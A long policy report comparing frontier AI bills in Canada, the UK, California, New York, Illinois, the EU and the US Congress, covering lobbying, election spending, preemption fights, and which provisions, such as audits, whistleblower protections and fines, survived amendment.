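Many civil society groups wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and start again. They objected that the government had written the bill without public consultation, and that the commissioner would work for the ministry that promoted the AI industry. They also argued that the bill focused on harm to individuals and neglected harm to communities, and that it did not cover national security agencies. Some critics thought the bill too strict and others thought it too weak, but their objections were not mainly about prison terms.

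The committee started voting on the privacy part of Bill C-27 in 2024 but did not get past it. The governing Liberals had no majority and needed another party's support to move the bill forward. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and that Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. The committee had not yet voted on Champagne's amendments to AIDA, so there is no way to know whether the offences would have survived.

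### The promised British bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the promise in weaker terms in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. By September 2026, the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Without a first text, nobody can tell whether ministers dropped particular provisions or lost interest in the bill.

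### How procedure affects what survives

In California and New York, a bill's sponsors had to satisfy a governor who could veto it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul used her position to replace most of the RAISE Act. No single person could veto the EU's AI Act. A few large governments could block it, but doing so would have meant losing the parts they wanted, so both sides had reason to settle on a threshold that excluded most companies.

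Canada's procedure gave opponents a different advantage. AIDA's fate depended on the committee's timetable and on how long the government lasted, much as an American federal bill depends on the end of a Congress. The whole bill failed, including its prison terms, its emergency order and its ordinary paperwork duties, so its failure is poor evidence that criminal penalties are especially hard to pass.

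The EU also left more decisions until after the vote than California did. The code of practice restored some independent testing that the Act had not required, and the Omnibus delayed duties that Parliament had already secured. In California, the text Newsom signed settled most of SB 53's requirements, so both sides had less to contest afterward.

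## How do companies and their opponents try to change a bill?

AI companies, investors, safety groups and unions use many of the same methods. They meet legislators and suggest wording, offer support in exchange for amendments, write public letters and spend money on elections. Companies can also offer voluntary commitments in place of a law, or ask Congress to override state laws they failed to stop. Business interests employ most of the lobbyists who work on AI in Washington. But in the 2026 midterm elections, the largest group favouring stricter AI rules, heavily backed by Anthropic, outspent its main rival.

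### Meetings and supplied wording

Much AI lobbying starts before anyone asks for a vote. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lobbyists brought slides and briefing papers to congressional offices to explain how the technology works. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called this "the primary thing that we do". Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, thought it worked because it built trust without asking a member to take a side on any bill. An aide who learned about training compute from a company's briefing will probably call that company when a bill on the subject arrives.

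Some firms are consulted before there is a bill. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports, citing current and former aides, that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, is regularly the first outsider that top White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides consult on moves affecting AI companies. If the firm talks them out of a provision at that stage, the provision never appears in a draft, so the amendments won't show its removal.

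Once a bill exists, lobbyists offer replacement text. Legislative staff are short of time, so a finished clause is more useful to them than a complaint. Lobbyists may offer anything from one changed term to a whole bill, like Anthropic's AEGIS draft. Safety groups do the same, as the Center for AI Policy did with its model bill in 2024.

Companies also hire people who know the offices they want to reach. Anthropic (2026) named seven lobbyists in its first-quarter federal report. One was a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was a House member's deputy chief of staff until January 2026.

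### What the lobbying reports reveal

Organizations that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they lobbied on, and who did the lobbying. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each set a company record for quarterly lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The table also includes their earlier quarters, based on Anthropic's own report, Quartz (2026) and PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The 2025 totals for the larger companies come from Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026).

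| Company | Period | Federal lobbying, all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | All of 2025 | Over $26 million |
| Amazon | All of 2025 | Over $17 million |
| Google | All of 2025 | Over $13 million |
| Nvidia | January–September 2026 | $6.04 million |
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $5.64 million |
| OpenAI | January–September 2026 | $3.75 million |

These are company totals, and only part of the money goes to AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that the big technology companies also lobby on privacy, digital taxes, content moderation and copyright. Nvidia also lobbies on 6G networks and quantum computing. It reports its spending under a tax-law definition that includes state lobbying, which Anthropic and OpenAI leave out. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the three companies' third-quarter spending at $7.5 million, but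 the amounts the companies reported add up to $5.79 million.

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists in 2025 (26%) had worked on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, up from 11% in 2022. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and business groups accounted for 82% of the hires, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 18%. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 774 organizations with lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, according to Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Public Citizen's broader search found 1,024.

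Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That figure leaves out what companies pay their own staff, and much of the work had nothing to do with frontier safety, since hospitals, banks and weapons manufacturers also lobby on AI.

The reports are even less helpful on particular provisions. In its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic named more than a dozen bills on subjects such as chip exports, military AI and children's safety online. It didn't name Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which was pending at the time, but it also listed "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", which could cover almost any AI bill. The form doesn't require companies to say whether they supported a bill or which words they wanted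 changed.

### Conditional support and public letters

A company that promises support in return for amendments gives the sponsor a reason to make them. Anthropic's 2024 letters on SB 1047 are the clearest example. The promise has to be believable, and the support has to help win votes or persuade the governor. A company that would oppose the bill in any form has less to offer, though it can still threaten a long fight. The sponsor risks amending the bill first and then getting only lukewarm support. Wiener, who sponsored SB 1047, made about half the changes Anthropic wanted and received only a partial endorsement.

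A public letter's influence depends on who signs it. The eight California Democrats in Congress who opposed SB 1047 made it easier for Governor Newsom, a Democrat, to veto a Democrat's bill. He vetoed it even though more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, several of which had opposed the bill, urged him in September 2024 to sign it. Legislators could hardly dismiss those employees as people who didn't understand the industry.

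### Predictions about costs and departures

Legislators have to judge claims about a bill's costs before it takes effect. Wiener told OpenAI that SB 1047 covered any developer doing business in California. This was a good answer to the threat of moving a head office, but companies might still have put their next laboratory somewhere else.

Compliance costs are easier to check. If a developer hired ten people at $500,000 a year each to write safety plans and handle reports, it would spend $5 million a year, equal to 5% of a $100 million training run. Delaying a release could cost far more, so companies have more reason to fight a power to block models than a requirement to publish documents.

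At the national level, the argument is that strict rules would give China the lead. Trump went further on September 14, 2026, when he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN reported. Two days earlier, Amodei had called for slower AI development, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who also lead AI companies, had agreed with him.

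Safety groups also rely on predictions, since the catastrophes they want to prevent have not happened. The break-in at Hugging Face helped them because it gave legislators an actual event to respond to.

### Trade associations

A trade association lets a company oppose a bill without signing anything. Google opposed SB 1047 partly this way. In Washington, Tanglis and O'Grady counted 91 lobbyists working on AI for the US Chamber of Commerce in 2025, compared with 63 for Microsoft and 55 for Meta.

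Membership in a trade association is weak evidence of what any one company wants. OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed about much of the legislation on frontier models, but both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House in 2025. An association needs a position that all its members can accept, so it is more likely to make broad complaints, such as the burden of differing state laws, than to propose a precise correction to one clause.

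Some business groups want more regulation. According to Lau and colleagues, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports and for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### Pressure on a governor

Once both chambers have passed a bill, its opponents have only the governor left to persuade. In New York, they can also ask for a new text, as OpenAI and Leading the Future did with the RAISE Act.

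Supporters of the bill used the same opportunity. The Verge reported that more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul in December 2025, asking her to sign the bill without changes. They had a harder task than the companies because they were asking her to give up her best chance to change the bill. She could give the companies most of what they wanted and still sign something called the RAISE Act.

### Election spending

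Besides lobbying legislators, companies and their opponents can spend money on elections to change who holds office. Most of the AI money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes it as a central committee with one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

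The group said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its committees reported $50.8 million to the Federal Election Commission for that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million, and by April 2026 they had given another $25 million between them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, were the other large donors.

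Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's contribution is about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties and relies on employees' contributions of up to $5,000 a year each.

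NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports what the two networks spent and how their candidates did.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

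The success rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Some of its riskier picks lost. Two committees, one in its network and one closely linked to it, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina.

Meta concentrated on state politics, where legislators write bills like SB 53. In 2025 it set up a committee with $20 million for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races that year, though actual spending may have differed.

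### The race against Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for an open Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill. The group's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, then spent over $8 million against him. In some advertisements, Think Big said little about AI safety and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities.

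He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". But groups supporting him had spent nearly twice as much as groups opposing him, and he faced several other well-known candidates. The result doesn't show that the industry's money beat him, let alone that voters disliked his law.

The money may have had more effect on people watching the race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, who argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of supporting AI regulation. A legislator in a close race has to take $8 million in spending seriously even if it might not work. But Bores's defeat also mobilized donors and activists on the other side, and Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's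 staff strongly objected.

Both networks then spent little on close general elections. An Intercept analysis of federal records up to late October, cited by HR NEWS, found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. By then the industry had become unpopular. Two thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, argued that legislators would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

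Winning candidates don't always do what their backers hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The group made a safer choice in supporting Jay Obernolte, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, who already wanted uniform national rules. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener to the US House, where he will be able to work on federal laws that could override his SB 53.

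### The campaign for federal preemption

Preemption would let companies deal with Congress once instead of fighting in every state. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz then rewrote the provision as a condition on federal broadband money, so states could keep their AI laws if they gave up the funds.

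Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Amodei argued against it in The New York Times. The Teamsters also opposed it, partly because they wanted states to be able to regulate driverless trucks. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version, then withdrew her support and sponsored an amendment to cut the whole provision. The Senate adopted her amendment 99–1 on July 1, 2025.

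The opposition was smaller than that vote suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain from voting for a losing provision, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes the opposition more accurately, saying that the moratorium's advocates couldn't get even 50 votes.

The episode is also a reason not to read too much into donations. Blackburn was the senator who got the moratorium removed from the budget bill, yet Texas Public Radio's *Big tech's big spending in politics* (2025) notes that Altman gave the legal maximum to both her and Cruz before the 2024 election, and that both later backed the bill.

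Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. Trump then threatened the states in his executive order of December 11. He also told officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, but only Congress could pass it.

By then some safety advocates were considering a trade. Transformer describes a proposal from two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, to accept broad preemption of state laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. Leicht expected worries about children and jobs to crowd out frontier safety, leaving safety advocates with less bargaining power later. Shakeel Hashim replied that if these advocates abandoned their allies, future coalitions would be much harder to build. He preferred to give up state laws only on subjects a federal law covered.

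The FRONTIER Act, introduced nine months later, came close to Hashim's version, with narrow preemption and binding federal rules. Trahan's November revision would concede even less to supporters of preemption, since stricter state laws would survive. In eighteen months, those supporters had gone from seeking a ban on state laws while offering nothing in return to bargaining over what the federal rules should contain. They could still get more from a clause in the year-end defence bill.

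### Promises in place of a law

Voluntary commitments by companies give undecided legislators a reason to wait before backing a bill. They can also be useful in themselves, because companies can start at once and legislators can later copy what works. SB 53's safety frameworks began as documents that developers published voluntarily.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. According to Infobae, they agreed to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and external audits. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Officials who thought a company had broken it could complain in public, but could not use it to fine the company or stop a model.

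The accord covers some of the same ground as the FRONTIER Act. Both involve outside auditors, but an auditor's warning could lead to an emergency order only under the bill. Under the accord, a company that disagreed with its auditor could carry on without breaking the law.

Trump had already chosen a voluntary approach to testing in an executive order of June 2, 2026, which lets companies give the government their models for a cybersecurity evaluation of up to 30 days before release. OpenAI backed the order and worked with the White House on it, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government. A company that helps design a voluntary test gains some influence over what officials later consider normal testing.

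The accord did not end the demand for legislation. Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline for a binding law less than two months later, and Trahan was making her bill stricter. Voters had also elected a new majority in Congress, so the accord's effect on the old one is hard to judge. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said two weeks before the signing that AI legislation could not be rushed.

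### Employees, unions and philanthropists

Employees can influence a bill by speaking out or by putting pressure on their employer. Staff protests over Brockman's donations, for example, cut off $25 million that no legislator could have stopped. Resignations attract more attention. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher left and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which added to the pressure on Congress. An employee's warning is useful evidence of what people inside a company fear, but legislators can't use it to work out which clause would help.

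Unions have members in every district and long experience of lobbying. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, opposed the 2025 moratorium. Their main concerns are jobs, surveillance at work and the use of performers' voices and faces, so they can be strong allies against preemption while caring little about whether a bill requires independent audits of frontier models. A compromise on preemption that protected workplace laws could win some of them over.

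Safety groups have less money for lobbying than the companies, and much of it comes from a few philanthropists. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded research, advocacy, and fellowships that place AI specialists in government. Politico reported in 2023 that some of these fellows worked in congressional offices that dealt with AI. The fellowships give these offices expertise they could not otherwise afford, and give the funder some influence over which dangers the offices hear about.

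People have the same concern about corporate briefings, though the funders here usually have no product to sell. Critics of Moskovitz point out that he was an early investor in Anthropic. Disclosure is a problem on this side too, because grants for research or fellowships don't count as lobbying, so they don't appear in lobbying reports.

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, seeking information about their funding as part of its legal dispute with Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home, and that it asked for his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. Whatever the intent, answering a subpoena leaves a group with a handful of staff less time to work on the bill.

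### Where the developers disagree

The companies disagree on how to regulate frontier AI. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic opposed the moratorium that summer and endorsed SB 53. The contrast was less clear a year later, because Anthropic's AEGIS draft would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk.

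Anthropic's opponents think it supports regulation out of self-interest. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused it in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. The theory is that strict rules burden small competitors more than a company with a large safety staff. This theory fits licensing, which would require every new entrant to get the government's permission, better than it fits SB 53, whose full duties apply only above $500 million in revenue.

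Companies lobby for favorable policies as well as against rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies also want an industrial policy that supports them, according to PYMNTS. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection when competitors share information. Such protection could help developers warn each other about a dangerous model, but it could also make it easier for them to coordinate in ways that hurt customers.

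### What policy experts told interviewers

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

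| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems officials think about | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials and the public learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials defer to prestigious people and firms | 7 |
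| Media capture | 7 |

Lobbying reports cover only part of the second row. The experts most often named agenda-setting, which would include early briefings and phone calls that don't show up in a bill's amendments. Wei and his colleagues recommended more technical expertise inside government, independent funding for research, and better access for civil society. Some of the fellowships that philanthropists pay for add technical expertise but don't provide independent funding, since the donors have views on policy.

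The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel. They don't measure how often companies use it or how well it works, and 17 people chosen for their expertise are not a random sample of those involved. Experts who follow the same debates may also repeat each other's impressions. The study predates Leading the Future and the 2026 elections, so the experts could not have considered the largest sums in this fight. Linking a company to a particular clause requires dated drafts and correspondence, such as the communications with Wiener's office that the California Senate declined to release.

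## Which provisions are cut most often, and which survive or return?

In the six bills compared below, legislators cut third-party audits most often, followed by whistleblower protection. They never cut a compute threshold, a duty to report incidents or a duty to publish a safety plan. Criminal penalties are harder to judge because few of the bills contained them. Some provisions return after being cut. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the yearly audit requirement that California and New York had dropped, and in September California passed two laws on who may audit AI.

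### Six bills compared

The table compares the earlier versions of each bill with its latest text. For the EU, the starting point is the text Parliament adopted in June 2023, and for the FRONTIER Act it is the discussion draft of June 2026. A provision is "cut" if an earlier version contained it but the latest does not, "narrowed" if the latest text has a weaker form of it, and "added" if a later version introduced it or made it clearly stricter.

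The count excludes Canada's AIDA, which lapsed before legislators voted on any changes. "Kept" in AIDA's column means only that the provision was still in the bill when it lapsed. The count includes SB 1047 because legislators amended it for months before the veto, but nothing in its column became law.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules | FRONTIER Act | Cut, out of amended bills that had it | Canada's AIDA (died whole) |
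|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties | Cut | Never included | Never included | Never included | Added | 1 of 2 | Kept |
| Ban or order stopping a release | Narrowed | Never included | Cut | Added | Added | 1 of 4 | Kept |
| Approval before release | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | None had it | Never included |
| Penalties before harm | Narrowed | Kept | Kept | Kept | Added | 0 of 5 | Kept |
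| New regulator | Narrowed | Never included | Added | Added | Added | 0 of 4 | Kept |
| Third-party audits | Added | Cut | Cut | Cut | Narrowed | 3 of 5 | Kept |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Kept | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | 0 of 1 | Never included |
| Shutdown capability | Narrowed | Never included | Never included | Never included | Never included | 0 of 1 | Never included |
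| Whistleblower protection | Kept | Narrowed | Cut | Kept | Cut | 2 of 5 | Never included |
| Size of fines | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Kept | Added | 0 of 5 | Kept |
| Incident reporting | Kept | Narrowed | Kept | Added | Narrowed | 0 of 5 | Kept |
| Published safety plans | Added | Kept | Kept | Never included | Kept | 0 of 4 | Kept |
| Compute threshold | Kept | Kept | Kept | Added | Kept | 0 of 5 | Never included |

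Some of the labels are judgement calls. The row on stopping a release covers both rules against releasing a dangerous model and officials' power to order a model off the market. SB 1047 lost its Frontier Model Division but kept a supervisory board, so its regulator is labelled as narrowed. The EU provision counted as an audit was a duty to involve independent experts, which the later code of practice partly restored. If that provision were excluded, the count for audits would be two of four.

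The rows total 46 cases in which an amended bill contained a provision at some point. Legislators cut the provision in 7 cases and narrowed it in 11. Three of the cuts were in the RAISE Act. Counting AIDA's lapse as a set of cuts would raise the figure for criminal penalties to two cuts in three cases, but it would also count incident reporting as cut, though nobody had voted to remove it.

### What the cuts have in common

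A common explanation is that companies fight hardest against provisions that can stop a release or send someone to prison, and tolerate those that only require disclosure. This explanation fits much of the table. Legislators cut SB 1047's perjury clause and New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases, while the duty to publish a safety plan survived in every bill that included it.

The explanation also fits the empty row on approval before release. Romney's bill would have let officials review and forbid a release, and Sanders and Casar's bill would require approval, but neither has come close to passing. Sponsors who expect to pass a bill seem to leave this requirement out from the start.

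Audits and whistleblower protection account for five of the seven cuts, though neither can stop a release or put anyone in prison. Both let people outside the company's management check its claims about itself. Suppose a developer's safety plan promises two weeks of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, but the developer tests for only two days. Readers of the published plan wouldn't know this. An auditor who read the test records would notice, and an engineer who felt safe from retaliation might report it. Legislators have tended to keep disclosure duties but weaken the means of checking whether the disclosures are true.

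New regulators are an exception. They can also check companies, yet all four amended bills that had one ended with one in some form. New York gained its office in the same negotiation that removed the ban. Companies may find a regulator easier to accept because its rules come later, giving them another chance to influence those rules.

The FRONTIER Act is another kind of exception because it gained emergency orders and a prison term between its June draft and its introduction. The June draft relied on the government's existing AI standards centre to certify auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive, whereas the July bill would create a new Under Secretary who could write binding rules. These additions show what the sponsors want, but not whether a chamber will accept them. Of the three enacted laws in the table, only the EU's lets officials order a model off the market, and none provides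 for prison terms for developers.

A provision listed as "never included" in one bill may also have been dropped from an earlier one. Wiener, for example, left SB 1047's release ban, customer checks and shutdown requirement out of SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act has two gaps of this sort. Under the U.S. House text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but developers would have no separate duty to maintain a way of shutting it down. A developer can easily switch off a model on its own servers, but may find it harder to stop copies running elsewhere. The bill also no longer lists "material failure of a safety mitigation" as a reportable incident, and it would forbid states to impose new duties to report such failures.

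The bills are not independent examples. Hochul started from California's text, and the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. A provision that appears in three bills may have survived one hard negotiation and then been copied into the other two. The counts are therefore a poor guide to a clause's odds of surviving in the next bill.

### What the surviving fines cost a company

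SB 53's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, and its full duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, which a company of that size brings in in about 17.5 hours. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue brings in $1 million in less than two hours, and one with $50 billion does so in about ten minutes.

| Maximum penalty | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $5 billion | Revenue of $50 billion |
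|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| Amended RAISE Act, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| RAISE Act of June 2025, later violation: $30 million | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach lasting 30 days: $30 million | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order defied for 90 days: $900 million | 180% | 18% | 1.8% |
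| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% | 3% |

Only the European fine increases with a company's size. The smallest company in the table would have to violate SB 53 about 15 times, and the largest 1,500 times, with the maximum penalty each time, to owe as much as the EU could fine it for one breach.

A company that cared only about money would comply if compliance cost less than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a $1 million fine is cheaper even if the state always finds out. With a $30 million fine, compliance is cheaper once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. Cutting audits lowers that chance, so it also weakens the fines.

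Real companies have reasons to comply besides the fine. A violation is embarrassing, injured people can use it in court, and the state can sue again. The largest laboratories were already publishing safety plans, so obeying the law costs them less than an extra $5 million. A small fine may be enough to make companies complete routine paperwork.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is less likely to deter a company when following its own plan would delay a profitable release. If the plan requires another month of testing and the company releases the model anyway, it breaks SB 53. If that month brings in $20 million in profit, the company can pay the fine and keep $19 million.

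### How Illinois brought back the audit

Illinois's AI safety bill, SB 315, began in January 2025 as a set of technical changes to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced*. Illinois legislators often file placeholder bills and replace the text later.

Two other AI bills were already before the Illinois Senate in February 2026. SB 3312, summarized in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), combined safety frameworks with incident reports and civil penalties. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If a developer had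 published both and its careless release had led to 200 deaths, the families could have lost their claim.

SB 315, by contrast, adds to the duties under existing law and doesn't limit existing rights to sue, though it creates no new right to sue over violations. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the replacement text, *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), on May 11. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the House approved it unanimously on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker announced that day that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and he did so on July 6.

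The table compares the May 11 amendment with the final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Provision | Amendment of May 11 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of yearly audits | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Start of the safety framework duty | No separate date | January 2028 |
| Auditor's independence | No specific rule | No financial interest in each other; pay can't depend on the result |
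| Auditor's competence | Must follow best practices | Must also follow accepted auditing standards and have experience with frontier safety experts |
| Violations the auditor must report | Any that it identifies | Material ones |
| What the company may hide from the state | Only what federal law requires | Trade secrets and security details too |
| Yearly filing to operate in Illinois | None | Required from January 2027 |
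| Local rules on frontier models | Not addressed | Forbidden |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | Same |

The later amendments delayed the audits by a year and let companies withhold more from the state, but they made the auditors more independent. An auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including the parts the company has redacted, though the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on company premises. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Attorney General can also request the report, but the company may redact that copy on the same grounds.

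The filing requirement resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop or deploy a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement on file. But the statement lists names, addresses and owners, and the law does not let the state's emergency management agency reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. A company that never files risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is 0.07% of $500 million.

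### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report on its models and tell the truth about them. The auditor does not decide whether the framework is good enough. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming developers' "compliance with their own standards".

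Suppose a framework allows release unless a model gives complete instructions for making a dangerous virus. A new model gives nine of the ten steps, and the company releases it. The auditor could correctly report that the company had followed its framework. The public would at least learn that the company had run the test, and outside experts could criticize the standard unless the company had redacted it.

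The law also penalizes developers that refuse an audit. A large developer that skipped it for five years could owe $1 million for the first year and $3 million for each of the other four, or $13 million in total. Hiring an auditor would be cheaper than paying those penalties if the auditor charged less than $2.6 million a year.

Little is known about what AI audits will cost. One clue is that METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face used about $400,000 in computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. That figure excludes METR's staff costs, and an incident investigation differs from a compliance audit. OpenAI, whose agents METR was investigating, provided the credits for free. Illinois bans a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not specify whether free computing counts as one.

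Apart from the audit, Illinois mostly copied weaker provisions from California and New York. Like California, it requires a report of a stolen model only if someone dies or is injured, and its special whistleblower section protects only employees whose jobs involve dealing with critical safety incidents. The 72-hour reporting deadline and the $3 million fine for later violations match New York's.

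### The audit moves to Congress

Obernolte and Trahan published their federal draft on June 4, six days after the Illinois legislature finished work on SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* argues that the timing was probably no coincidence and that the draft built on the Illinois audit and greatly expanded it.

The FRONTIER Act's section on compliance audits repeats much of the Illinois law almost word for word, including the list of what an audit report must contain. But it covers companies with far less revenue. Skipping an audit for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million under the federal bill, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

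For the largest companies, the bill adds licensed auditors, which Illinois lacks. They would judge the precautions themselves and report at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for example after a serious incident. Because few such auditors exist, the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are from the industry.

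### California prepares the auditors

California's approach is almost the reverse of Illinois's. The state has set up a system for recognizing good auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Newsom signed SB 813, by state Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, on September 9, 2026.

SB 813 changed more than almost any other bill in this field. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show three main designs:

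- In 2025, the Attorney General would have approved private organizations to certify AI models. In an injury lawsuit, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise.
- In January 2026, a new state commission replaced the Attorney General, and the presumption disappeared.
- The final version has no commission. The existing Government Operations Agency must set up a process by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks.

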